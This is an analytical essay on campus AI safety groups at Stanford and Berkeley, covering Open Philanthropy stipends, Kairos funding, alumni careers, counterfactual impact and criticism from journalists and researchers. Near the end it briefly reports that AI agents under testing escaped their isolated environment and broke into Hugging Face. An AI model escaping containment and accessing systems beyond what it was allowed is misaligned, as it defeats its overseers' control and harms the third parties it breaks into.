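Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy replied to the article in the discussion under *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (Lizka, 2023). He wrote that $80,000 was the most a student might get for taking a year off to organize full-time in an expensive city, and that most grants to organizers were much smaller. He added that nearly all the groups Open Philanthropy funded had budgets far below $100,000. One American group's typical budget included about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for an annual retreat, or $7,500 altogether.

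Part-time rates support his account. Open Philanthropy later offered American undergraduates roughly $21 to $27 an hour. An organizer who worked ten hours a week, as Mukobi had assumed, would earn between $6,300 and $8,100 over Stanford's 30 teaching weeks, about a tenth of the sum in the article. Rates had been somewhat higher before, so an organizer in 2022-23 may have earned more.

Gertler accepted the Post's estimate that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on AI over eight years, if one counted much of its EA and existential risk spending. Less than 5% of that, or up to $25 million, had gone to student activities such as groups and courses.

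The largest individual awards went to people who had already graduated or left their degrees. Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship — 2022 Cohort* describes eight fellows, including Jeyapragasan and Jack Ryan, a recent Stanford mathematics graduate. Another donor funded one of them, and the other seven shared $1.92 million over two years, an average of about $274,000 each. Jeyapragasan was by then working with groups in Cambridge, Massachusetts, so his fellowship is not evidence of spending at Stanford.

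### Whether to pay students

Zabel wanted community building to be a "highly compelling career path". She wrote that organizers had to master difficult subjects, advise their peers and run events, often while studying for a degree and without a full-time manager. Good organizers had other options, and some had turned to work she considered less valuable after getting low offers.

She also cited a survey of people working on the projects Open Philanthropy cared about most. Of the credit they gave to EA-related sources for their careers, 6% to 7% went to EA groups, including roughly 4% to 5% to student groups. Few AI safety groups existed at the time, so the survey is better evidence about EA groups than about groups like SAIA.

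One of her examples shows how highly she valued a good group. She was confident that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour was worthwhile if it made a very strong group five percentage points more likely. For one organizer working 300 hours a year, the raise would cost $4,500. Twenty such raises would cost $90,000 and produce one additional very strong group on average. If each group had four organizers and all of them got the raise, the cost would be $360,000.

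But she thought higher pay might attract people who only pretended to share Open Philanthropy's goals. An organizer's results are hard to measure, and her team had little time to check them. She hoped more staff would help the team avoid funding the wrong people. She also expected some outsiders to see the pay as frivolous, but she would rather explain a good but unusual decision than abandon it. By August 2022 the organizer program had evaluated 78 people directly and offered money to 47 of them, or 60%.

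Pay could also influence sincere students. The Post described how grants, travel and leadership roles for inexperienced graduates help build a close-knit community. A student who gets income, friends and job prospects from AI safety has more to lose by deciding that the danger is exaggerated. This criticism is plausible, but there is little evidence about how often students are influenced this way. Open Philanthropy's published findings don't cover whether paid organizers were less likely than volunteers to change their minds.

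In later surveys, Open Philanthropy found that stipends made organizers more motivated and, by their own account, more effective. Organizers also worked longer hours, and some could not have organized at all without the money. But many said that other students had a mildly or moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they themselves were reluctant to mention them. Open Philanthropy also noted that student groups in other fields rarely pay undergraduates for part-time organizing.

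Open Philanthropy decided to stop offering stipends to undergraduate organizers who applied after 31 December 2024. Students who had already applied could be paid through the end of the academic year. Open Philanthropy wanted organizers to spend their "weirdness points" on unusual ideas about AI or altruism rather than on defending their pay. It continued to pay graduate students because paying them is more common and their time is probably worth more. CEA took over funding for EA groups, while AI safety groups could still apply to Open Philanthropy for expenses.

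Some readers objected to the decision. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, an organization close to the EA community, argued that giving up a cost-effective use of money to look frugal is wasteful. He thought organizers would also find the decision harder to explain than their pay, which they could have defended as cost-effective, since they would have to admit that the funder had abandoned a good use of money because other students might think it odd. Another reader replied that reputation is part of cost-effectiveness, especially for a group whose purpose is to attract people, so a funder can reasonably count it against stipends if they discourage recruits.

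One reader raised a different objection, that unpaid organizing gives an advantage to students whose families can support them, and proposed keeping stipends at the usual campus wage for students who need to earn money. Open Philanthropy's own finding that some people could not organize without pay supports this objection. A need-based stipend would probably also be easier to defend to other students than a general one.

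By 2025, groups commonly requested $2,000 to $10,000 a year for expenses, according to Open Philanthropy, which paid American graduate students about $25 to $32 an hour. Applicants did not need organizing experience.

### Kairos, BERI and influence over teaching

Before Kairos began making grants, it supported student groups with Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project — AI Safety University Group Support* describes a grant of $886,285 for advising, workshops, residencies and mentorship. Longterm Wiki's page of the same title dates the grant to October 2024. Nine months later, Open Philanthropy transferred most of its funding for AI safety groups to Kairos, explaining that no one had been a clear candidate for this role before.

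SAIA and BASIS would now apply to Kairos for funding, while EA groups had already moved to CEA at the start of 2025. According to a post on the EA Forum, Kairos is a direct spinout of CEA.

Pathfinder offered $500 starting grants and budgets that came with mentorship. Covarrubias and Topaz also offered experienced organizers grants without mentorship, including extra money for single events such as hackathons. BASIS held a hackathon the following winter, but it is unclear whether Kairos helped pay for it. Selected graduate students could still receive stipends, and BERI might hire them as contractors or employees.

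BERI's role is mostly practical. According to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — University Collaboration Program*, it provides university researchers and programs with services that are difficult or impossible to get through a university's administration. This is probably why BERI helped pay for SERI's summer fellowships even though Stanford could accept grants itself. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy gave BERI $70,000 to support more university collaborations. Under Pathfinder, organizers get spending cards through BERI that make their purchases easier to track.

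Grant records cannot show whether any of these organizations influenced what students taught. A funder can affect a reading list without commenting on it, by choosing which organizers to pay. Bergal looked for organizers who were open-minded and understood their subject well, and she worried that weak organizers would misrepresent important ideas. An organizer who thought the danger from AI was exaggerated might meet those criteria but would have less reason to apply.

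Open Philanthropy's grants did not produce agreement at SERI. Edwards accepted them together with Luby, but still told the Washington Post that AI would not take over the computers it would need to end humanity. Student groups also had reasons besides funding to choose similar readings. Richard Ngo's curriculum was free and ready to use, and BASIS could save time by copying Harvard's policy syllabus.

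Kairos has more opportunity to influence groups than Open Philanthropy had. When Open Philanthropy launched its organizer program in 2022, it offered money without mentorship or retreats. Kairos's mentors talk with organizers regularly and help them plan, and organizers can use a shared library of dozens of articles on running a group. Comparing groups' syllabuses from before and after they joined Pathfinder would test this influence much better than looking at the size of their grants.

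## How many researchers the groups have produced

Neither SAIA nor BASIS appears to publish a count of members who went on to work in AI safety, although both set out to produce AI safety researchers. The programs around the groups are also vague about numbers. Topaz, Baron and Covarrubias (2025) wrote in *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* that earlier SPAR projects had led to full-time job offers, but did not say how many.

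Stanford EA, the group that SAIA split off from, has an alumni page with five entries. Three of them still have the placeholder "Alumni Name" above a description such as a doctoral researcher in biosecurity, so a reader can check only two of the five careers. Felipe Calero Forero, who graduated in 2023, has done research on AI policy at GovAI and the RAND Corporation. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who organized AI safety groups in Cambridge, Massachusetts, now works on strengthening democracy at Civitech, so a count today would probably leave him out, although one from 2022 would have included him.

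### Where the organizers went

Gabe Mukobi has become an AI safety researcher. By spring 2024, he had two computer science degrees from Stanford and a research fellowship at RAND, and was about to start a doctorate at UC Berkeley. He was working on evaluating and securing language models and preventing their misuse. He co-wrote a paper with Max Lamparth and Anka Reuel, who later taught Stanford's course on AI governance. In November 2025, his profile on the forum LessWrong, under the name Gabe M, still described him as a technical AI governance researcher.

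Mukobi founded SAIA after Stanford Effective Altruism had introduced him to AI safety, so SAIA did not recruit him. Running SAIA may have helped his career, but if a student group brought him into the field, it was Stanford Effective Altruism.

Aaron Scher, who shared SAIA's research materials with the Berkeley organizers, is even harder to credit to one group. *Aaron Scher*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists a psychology degree from Pitzer College in 2022. He spent the next year learning and "helping grow the field", did research at MATS in summer 2023, and managed four research teams through SPAR. In July 2024 he joined MIRI, where he studies ways to verify international agreements on AI. SAIA, MATS and SPAR could each count him as a success, but he was not a Stanford undergraduate whom SAIA persuaded to change careers.

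The clearest case at Berkeley is George Ingebretsen, a former co-president of the university's AI safety club, presumably BASIS. While still an undergraduate, he interned at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and was finishing an interpretability project with a researcher at Apollo Research. He planned to graduate early and start full-time work in September 2025. *Remote Labor Index*, an October 2025 paper on how much remote work AI can automate, has a co-author named Ingebretsen, according to the computer science bibliography dblp, and this is probably the same person. It is unclear where he works now.

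Other researchers have ties to Berkeley but no clear tie to BASIS. According to his AI Frontiers page, Adam Khoja graduated from Berkeley and does technical and policy research at the Center for AI Safety. He and Mukobi helped write *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper on whether AI safety benchmarks measure progress in safety.

Michael Chen, a former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, now advises California's emergency services office on AI, according to his MATS profile. He previously worked on policy at METR, and before that at the payments company Stripe, according to his METR profile. Neither profile mentions BASIS. Counting everyone with a Berkeley connection would credit the group with careers it may not have influenced.

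Some researchers who help run the groups may not have entered the field because of them. Aiden Kim, for example, does policy research at the Center for AI Safety and helps organize Berkeley's effective altruism group.

Mukobi, Scher and Ingebretsen each helped run or support one of the groups, and their later work in AI safety is public. There are almost certainly others. These three careers show that organizers can become researchers, but they are very weak evidence about the 100 students who had completed SAIA's discussion groups by mid-2023. Organizers tend to be the most committed members of a student group, and people who went into finance have little reason to mention SAIA on a personal website.

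### Asking researchers how they got there

Surveying people already in the field could make up for the groups' poor records. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports the best-known attempt. Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were doing, or interested in, "longtermist priority work", meaning work on problems that could affect the distant future. AI safety is only part of that work. The survey asked respondents in several ways what had been important in their path to it.

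The 4% to 5% of credit that Claire Zabel reported for student groups probably came from this survey. That figure predates SAIA and BASIS and combines all universities, with no separate result for Stanford or Berkeley. There seem to be no published results from a comparable survey since then.

A new survey could show how many researchers had once been in a group, but not what share of a group's members became researchers, because it would miss people who joined a reading group and then did something else.

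*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses a dataset of more than 600 people who had completed AI safety fellowships. Most of those working in AI safety were at nonprofits. However, the dataset covers only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, and the author used "subjective judgement" to decide who counted as working in AI safety. The author also noted that people are much less likely to list the less competitive programs. A student reading group is less competitive than any of these fellowships, so this method would probably miss most of the people in SAIA's reading groups.

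### Counts from Georgia Tech and MIT

Georgia Tech's group does publish a number, which helps show what a good year might look like. The organizers placed more than 15 members in 2025-26, which they called "an outlier year". *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* lists places at MATS, METR, Anthropic's fellowship program, the Georgia House of Representatives and the American Enterprise Institute, among others. The total combines full-time jobs with paid fellowships, which may last only a few months, and some of the policy jobs may involve little research, so the number of new researchers may be smaller than the number of placements.

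Some of the 15 may not have been students. The organizers accepted about 169 people into their introductory programs over the year, and 27 of them were not students.

The success rate also depends on whether the organizers count dropouts. Fifteen placements would be 9% of the 169 people who started, but 15% of the roughly 100 who would have finished at the group's dropout rates. Both figures are rough, since some of the people placed had joined in earlier years.

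A group's total can be too low if it loses touch with former members. For example, it would miss a SAIA reader from 2022 who took a job in AI safety in 2025 without telling anyone. But missing data usually inflate success rates, because people with good news are more likely to reply.

MIT AI Alignment reports 43 papers by members and alumni and more than 300 active members. Papers are easier to verify than careers, but one member could have written several, and alumni may have written theirs years after leaving. Membership is open to students from other universities in the Boston area. Applicants must have completed the group's introductory program or have equivalent experience, so some arrive already trained. Members get free computing and a 24-hour office, which probably helps them finish papers whether or not the group brought them into the field.

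Neither number would be a fair target for SAIA or BASIS, because Berkeley and Stanford students live near many more AI safety employers than students in Atlanta do. The Berkeley and Stanford groups should therefore have more placements even if they are no better than Atlanta's.

### How many would have entered the field anyway

A complete list of placements would still not give a group's counterfactual effect. Take an invented group with ten members who found jobs in AI safety. If each had a 30% chance of entering the field anyway, three of the ten would be expected to do so, and the group produced seven additional researchers:

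10 × (1 − 0.3) = 7

If each of the ten people placed had an 80% chance of becoming a researcher without the group, the group added only two researchers on average. The list of names and jobs would be the same whatever that chance was.

BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, followed up 342 alumni of an alignment course for its report *2022 AI alignment course impact*. It estimated that 123 now worked roughly full-time on AI safety, of whom 18 had already done so at the start. The course therefore brought at most 105 people into full-time work on AI safety.

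But 85 of the 105 had said when they applied that they wanted to work in AI safety, and had tentative plans to do so. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans. After comparing these plans with what people did later, BlueDot concluded that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course. If that is true of all 20 and none of the 85, about 19% of the new careers would not have happened without the course, which is close to the pessimistic case in the invented example.

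That may understate the course's effect. Some of the 85 might have given up without it, and BlueDot reported that it helped others find useful jobs sooner. If the course brought each of the 85 into the field six months early, it would add about 43 years of work, as much as four more researchers would do in careers of ten or eleven years. BlueDot did not publish how much time people saved, so six months is only an illustration.

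By a similar calculation, if SAIA's first 100 readers had done as well as BlueDot's alumni, about six would have entered the field because of the group. The true figure could easily be lower, since Mukobi planned to accept anyone who left a name and email address. It could also be higher, because SAIA offered its most promising readers much more individual help than an online course usually can.

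Student groups also attract people who were already likely to become researchers. In a comment on *Lessons from a Year of University AI Safety Field Building*, a Georgia Tech organizer estimated that fewer than 5% of new undergraduates who asked to do research with the group had no previous exposure to technical research. The others might have become researchers in another subject, so the group could still have influenced their choice of field, but it can't take much credit for making them researchers. The Georgia Tech finding that nearly everyone likely to stay in AI safety showed an early interest supports the same conclusion.

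Programs rarely collect better evidence of their impact than their participants' own guesses. Kairos, which runs the Pathfinder program for organizers, quotes a student in Brazil who believed his group would not exist without Pathfinder, or would be "around 5 times less impactful" if it did. Nobody can check whether he is right, and Kairos chose the quote for a page that recruits applicants.

### One researcher, several programs

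A student might join a SAIA reading group, do a SPAR project the next spring and then get into MATS. If all three programs count that student, their counts will add up to three researchers instead of one. Dividing the credit equally would fix the total but would be arbitrary. The reading group may have changed the student's plans while the later programs only taught skills, or the student may have joined the reading group because they already hoped to get into MATS.

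The largest dispute over credit at Stanford would be about MATS, which Stanford EA says its members "incubated." Kidd, who co-leads MATS, reports that its fellowships have supported 446 researchers. Stanford's student organizers deserve some credit for starting MATS, and full credit would mean they had a large effect on the field even if SAIA's reading groups changed few careers. But 446 is not an estimate of how many researchers they produced, because MATS chose its own mentors, raised much more money and left Stanford in 2023, and some of the 446 would have become researchers without it.

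A group can also place someone in a program without adding a researcher to the field. If a fellowship has 60 places and a SAIA member takes one, another applicant is turned away. The field gains only if that applicant would have left it, or if the SAIA member does better work than the applicant would have done. This matters more for the competitive fellowships on Georgia Tech's list than for jobs that employers struggle to fill.

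### Is there still time to train?

All of these counts are based on the assumption that a new researcher will have years to be useful. But at Stanford in November 2026, Jacob Coxon advised that technically minded students had about a year to contribute at the leading AI companies. According to Grayson, Coxon expected recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help, to take over after that.

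A student who joined an introductory group in fall 2026 would spend the first term reading and perhaps the second on a part-time project, which would leave little of Coxon's year. At Georgia Tech, the organizers supervised six research projects themselves and expected only two to produce publishable work, both much later than they had hoped.

Asya Bergal, who has funded student groups through Open Philanthropy, is more optimistic about training. Writing as abergal, she said that people, including some university students, often start doing useful work less than a year after first getting involved. She therefore thought most training and recruiting would be worthwhile even if advanced AI arrived very soon. She accepted that the objection was partly right for much younger people, such as high school students.

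Bergal saw many careers through her job, but probably an unrepresentative sample, since funders hear most about people who succeed quickly. Scher's career moved fast, but not as fast as her estimate. He started independent alignment research a year after graduating and joined MIRI a year after that. He may well have done useful work before MIRI hired him, so his case doesn't contradict her estimate, but it suggests the estimate is more realistic for a first contribution than for a full-time job.

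Coxon's deadline was for technical work at the leading companies, while the training Bergal defended can also lead to policy work. Coxon wants governments to slow AI development down and to monitor chips so that no more than 5% of AI computing power goes to training new models. Someone would have to design the checks, which is close to what Scher does at MIRI. Mukobi, who has a technical background, also moved into governance. Their careers suggest that technical training could remain useful after AI systems do most of the research at the companies, as long as people still decide what the companies may build.

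A slowdown would also make longer technical study more worthwhile. Coxon called alignment science the most pressing scientific subject, and he wants a limit on AI training partly to give researchers more time for it. If governments adopted such a limit soon, a first-year student could plausibly finish a degree in time to contribute. Without one, student groups would do better to focus on graduate students and others who can start useful work within months, and to steer many beginners toward policy.

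## Journalism, interview research and the criticism of campus recruiting

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who ran or funded the student groups. The two main outside accounts are a July 2023 Washington Post article about Stanford, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted, and a 2024 study of the AI safety community by Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues. A criticism that appears in both may have only one origin, because the Post quoted Ahmed, and she said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that her team's work had partly inspired the newspaper's reporting.

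### What the Washington Post documented

The Post quoted six people. Paul Edwards and Stephen Luby taught Stanford's class on human extinction, and Gabe Mukobi had founded SAIA. Ahmed was a researcher at Princeton. Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, criticized the movement, and Mike Levine gave a statement for Open Philanthropy. Only Mukobi had been a student in the group. The Post quoted no one who had only attended a SAIA reading group or who had left one, so the article is much better evidence of how the organizers recruited than of how recruiting affected students.

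The Post's reporting on the organizers was mostly solid. It quoted two of Mukobi's emails and his public plan, and found that AI safety groups had started on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe in a year and a half. Its figure for organizers' pay was weaker, since few students could expect to earn that much.

The Post also shortened a quotation about Mukobi's decision to avoid targeted outreach to "unaligned AI professors", making it sound like a settled policy of keeping away from experts who disagreed. In the plan, the decision was temporary and had an exception for short talks in the professors' classes.

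The Post claimed more broadly that wealthy technology philanthropists were recruiting "an army of elite college students". By its own count, 100 students had completed SAIA's discussions. It also wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted young people to enter top companies and "agitate for change from the inside", but quoted no document stating this aim. Open Philanthropy did pay for student groups and care about careers. But Mukobi came to AI safety through a student club, so recruitment by philanthropists only partly explains why students became involved.

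One detail from Edwards doesn't fit that story well. Some students in his class worried more about AI destroying humanity than about the immediate dangers he had expected them to raise. The class began in spring 2019, before SAIA existed and when Stanford Effective Altruism was still very small. If Edwards noticed this worry in the first year or two, some students had probably found the idea without much help from campus recruiters.

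### How Ahmed and her colleagues studied the field

In the podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed explained how her study began. As a graduate student at Berkeley, she kept meeting a close-knit group at AI events who were interested in ideas such as effective altruism. When Sam Bankman-Fried began giving away large sums through the FTX Future Fund in 2022, she wanted to see how the group's influence would grow and how outsiders came to the group. Some of these outsiders were computer science professors who treated the money as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it.

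Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", which shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They conclude that building the community and producing its research strengthen each other. A newcomer, for example, can get career advice on a forum and later publish research there. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organizations, where they continue to influence debates about AI.

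The paper opens with an undergraduate who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, goes to work building language models, and only later realizes how much influence the community has gained. Ahmed and colleagues call this scenario hypothetical but close to a real path. That is plausible, but none of the four parts of the community they examined is a campus group, and a hypothetical example is not evidence of how many students follow this path.

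Ahmed also interviewed people in the field. She told Overthink that most were "very earnest" and that not all of them identified as effective altruists. Princeton CITP, the technology policy center where she worked, announced a talk on two projects with the same colleagues, the study of the community and another on how people who work on alignment do their jobs. At least some of the interviews probably belong to the second project, so it would be a mistake to treat the 2024 paper as a set of interviews with campus recruits.

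*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the 2024 paper an ethnography and highlights two of its findings, that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that a fairly small group has had an outsized influence on policy. As a remedy, it proposes a code under which researchers would publish their materials and disclose the results of attempts to find faults in their work. Outsiders could then check a claim without knowing the person who made it.

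Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left other communities, such as AI ethics, largely out of their study, so they can't show that AI safety is more close-knit or more dependent on reputation than other young fields.

Their paper appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of the online journal First Monday. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, had the contributors review one another's papers. Metcalf told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative, or too quick to generalize about people. He blamed pressure within computing not to criticize the field. He may be right, but reviewers who are critics themselves are not the best people to judge whether a paper is too negative.

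### Attention to present harms

Gebru and other AI ethicists argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as racist mortgage algorithms and models trained on artists' work without payment. "The conversation is just hijacked," Gebru told the Washington Post. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil make a scholarly version of this argument in *AI going rogue?* (2025). They think speculation about existential risk hinders regulation of current harms, and they want more attention to how society uses AI and less to the worst possible outcome.

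Levine agreed that algorithmic racism deserves a strong response. But he argued that it and the larger danger both arise because AI systems don't behave as their programmers intend. He added that Open Philanthropy had focused on risks that others neglected because they seemed speculative, and compared this with its work on pandemics before the coronavirus.

The argument about a common cause applies only to some harms. A bank may not have meant its algorithm to discriminate. But when a company trains a model on artists' work without paying them, or a government uses AI for surveillance, the system does what its owner wants, so better alignment would not prevent these harms.

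Levine's point about neglect was stronger in 2016, when Open Philanthropy began prioritizing AI risk, than in 2023. Ahmed noted that 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization linked to effective altruism, had recommended AI safety partly because so few people worked on it. With so much new money, she said, the field was no longer neglected. Her claim is hard to dispute if it refers to funding, but a field can grow quickly and still be small compared with the problem.

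Neither Gebru nor Levine gave evidence of where students' attention went. Joining SAIA draws a student away from AI ethics if they would otherwise have studied algorithmic discrimination, but not if they would have joined a finance club. Ahmed and colleagues' imaginary undergraduate starts out interested in the ethics of technology, the case that should worry Gebru most.

Such a student might find it hard to return. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes AI safety and AI ethics as fields that often share terms but differ in motivation and scope. A reading group could reduce the problem with little effort by spending a week on research from the other field.

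### Forums and expert review

Edwards has a more specific complaint about how the field checks its ideas. He thought its online forums bypassed experts and had created "a kind of alternate universe" without the academic world. He did notice that the forums work somewhat like peer review, because authors revise their posts in response to comments, and he liked how readable the posts were.

A first-year student in an introductory group will probably learn more from a clear post about a machine learning paper than from the paper itself. But clear writing can also make a weak argument more persuasive, and beginners are the least able to notice the weakness.

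Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives evidence for both sides. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety organization Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Machine learning researchers of all kinds now share papers before review, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviewing. Edwards was therefore comparing the forums with peer review in a field where it works less well than in many others.

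However, some language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream academic venues and "rediscover" methods that already exist. A knowledgeable reviewer would probably catch such duplication. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave three main reasons for not publishing in the usual venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, they didn't know how to write such papers, or they were too busy. The first reason supports Edwards, since the researchers who gave it wanted to reach only their colleagues.

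Transformer, which has published criticism of the AI safety field, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving also funds student groups that lead into the field.

Researchers can also post a first draft on a forum, collect comments and submit a paper later. Some student projects, including SPAR's misinformation paper, have reached academic venues. This defense works well for experiments, but less well for the broad arguments about catastrophe that introductory groups read first, many of which began as essays or books.

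Expert caution also has drawbacks. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, explains that scholars became wary of predictions after earlier researchers promised too much and damaged the field's reputation. By November 2026, the researcher found it very hard to name a concrete task that colleagues would confidently say AI could not do soon. A 2022 reading group that discussed only what cautious academics would endorse might have prepared its members poorly for the next four years.

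When asked in 2023 whether AI could take over all the computers it would need to end humanity, Edwards said "Not happening", because there would be too many people in the loop for the next 20 or 30 years. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. This weakens his argument, since the people in the loop did not stop the agents, but it does not show that AI could take over all the computers it would need.

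### Pressure to agree

Mukobi said he understood the concern when the Post's reporter told him that some people considered the movement cultish. The article did not name anyone who had made the charge. The charge has persisted. In November 2026, AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* reported accusations of cult-like behavior and alarmism against effective altruism.

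Banerjee (2023) made a more useful criticism in *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, written just after he resigned as president of Columbia University's effective altruism group and left the movement. He criticized how university groups reason, argued that retreats can be manipulative and thought paying organizers might do harm. In his view, groups that claimed to be open often treated members who reached different conclusions as if they had not understood the evidence.

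Banerjee knew Columbia best and relied on conversations with organizers for his view of other selective universities. He also admitted that he had written more aggressively than he first intended. His evidence is about effective altruism groups, which ask members to compare all the world's problems, whereas SAIA asks them to consider one. His criticism could still apply to SAIA, because SAIA also planned retreats and regular individual meetings, and the core readings it probably used for the first three weeks did not argue against the risk.

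Organizers and funders reply that they want students to think for themselves. The Global Challenges Project, which runs student workshops on existential risk, tells visitors to its website, "You're right to be skeptical of these claims". It also invites them to spend three days discussing the claims, with expenses paid.

In the post by Bergal and Zabel about funding organizers, Bergal asked for open-minded people. She also preferred a small core of members who discussed the subject in depth to a group focused on attracting more people. But Zabel wrote that people emotionally committed to the same goals tended to produce better results in the long run. An organizer can be both committed and open-minded, but a funder that looks for commitment will not often choose a skeptic to lead the discussion.

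Students can also leave, and many do. Georgia Tech's technical groups lost about half of their members in 2025-26, which would be unlikely if the groups had strong control over them. But departures can make a group more uniform without any pressure. If the doubters stop coming, the students who remain will mostly agree, and an organizer may think the readings persuaded them. To find out whether they did, a group would have to ask students for their views before the first meeting and follow up with those who left.

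Before her study, Ahmed met people in effective altruism clothing who told her that they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. This suggests that friendship can keep people in a movement even when its arguments have not convinced them.

### Too many people with the same background

Ahmed found that the people drawn to the field had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. Many had read the same few books, including *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk. She told Overthink that the community was less interdisciplinary than its reputation.

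Her example came from her own research on China. She thought people in AI safety too readily accepted the idea that a dangerous technology would be better built by the United States than by China, and that they overlooked authoritarian tendencies in democracies. A group with more members who had studied China might at least have debated that idea.

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which surveyed 93 people working on AI safety or ethics, gives some idea of who is in the wider field. About 91% were in North America or Europe, and 71% worked in academia. Only 32 did mainly technical research, while 26 studied AI's place in society, 25 worked on governance and 10 on questions of value.

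That is a wider range of subjects than Ahmed described, but the researchers recruited respondents mainly at a conference for both safety and ethics, and sometimes sought out people from underrepresented areas, so the mix partly reflects their choices. The respondents were also established researchers, not students who had just joined a campus group. SAIA and BASIS don't appear to publish what their members study.

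Mukobi's plan to recruit from policy and entrepreneurship clubs could have given SAIA a wider mix of students, but he also planned to put students with similar backgrounds in the same reading group. Grouping them this way makes it easier to set the level of discussion, though computer science students are then less likely to hear objections from law or history students. Organizers could keep separate groups for technical readings and mix the students for the weeks on risk and policy.

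Technical research requires technical training, so a group that aims to produce alignment researchers will always attract many programmers. Ahmed's criticism is more serious for the broader questions in the introductory readings, such as how governments and companies would behave if AI became very powerful, because programmers have no special expertise in those questions.

### The Stanford Review and the politics of a slowdown

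In mid-2023, Mukobi thought that by the end of that year people could be discussing AI safety at the dinner table, as they do climate change. By fall 2026 it was a subject of national politics. That September, Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration had attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Critics of the administration called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern.

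The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made a related charge on 29 October. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) described a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists in Silicon Valley to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. According to the article, they exploited three events: the Hugging Face break-in, an open letter from AI company employees called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

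Many of the individual facts come from public records, but the facts do not establish a plan.

| What the records show | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Two members of Congress introduced AI bills on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Anthropic ranks first or second among contributors to each member's campaign. | Whether the donations influenced the bills. The members belong to opposing parties, and politicians often respond quickly to alarming news. |
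| Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organize the open letter. | Whether effective altruists directed them, or why so many employees signed. |
| Page Hedley of Guidelight spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016. He was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. | Whether the money has any connection with his present work. FTX collapsed in 2022, and he was a director from 2024 to 2025. |
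| Steven Adler of Guidelight gave money to a political committee whose funding comes mostly from a group that Anthropic supports. | Whether he coordinated with Anthropic or simply supported the same policies. |

These records show that some people who favor a slowdown know one another and share donors, which is useful to know, particularly when an organization calls itself independent. But people with similar beliefs often attend the same conferences and support the same causes without a common plan. Better evidence of a plan would be messages or meeting notes from before the break-in that describe how to use such an event.

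Wang names no student group in this account of the bills, the letter and the two nonprofits. The people in it are professionals and politicians, so the article provides little evidence about whether SAIA or BASIS recruits students for a political program. To show that they do, a reporter would have to trace people from the student groups into the campaign, or establish that organizers told members which policies to support.

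In 2024, Metcalf raised a more general concern, telling Hendrix that nonprofits linked to effective altruism were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. He wondered how many other views this crowded out. Members of student groups can go on to such programs, and BASIS openly trains students in AI policy. But training people for policy work is different from telling them what views to hold, and Georgia Tech's recent placements included the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organization.

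Coxon's case also shows why a coordinated campaign is hard to distinguish from ordinary campus debate. A critic of AI companies could reach a Stanford audience without help from an AI safety club. Coxon left Anthropic in September and spoke at Stanford two months later, at an event sponsored by a university institute. A photograph in Grayson's report shows him in conversation with Rob Reich, who teaches AI governance at Stanford.

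Other critics have the opposite political worry. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argued in November that the movement's ties to AI companies were now too strong, and that it was too willing to let AI take charge of the future. Both criticisms have some basis, since some effective altruists work at the companies while others campaign to slow them down. A student group that sends members to Anthropic and also teaches them to regulate it will probably face both criticisms.

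### Critical AI at Stanford

Stanford students who want to criticize AI companies no longer have to join a group concerned with extinction. Stanford Critical AI launched in March 2026 with a grant from the university's McCoy Family Center for Ethics. Its seven founders come from fields including computer science, law, biology and sociology. Most are graduate students or researchers, but undergraduates can join. The eight faculty advisors include Reich and Terry Winograd, an emeritus professor of computer science.

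Stanford Critical AI set out its program in the manifesto *Stanford, are you awake?* The group wants governments to treat AI as a "normal technology", like electricity or aviation, with rules for each sector and people in control. It opposes the idea that AI's path is inevitable, and asks who benefits from the technology and who pays for it.

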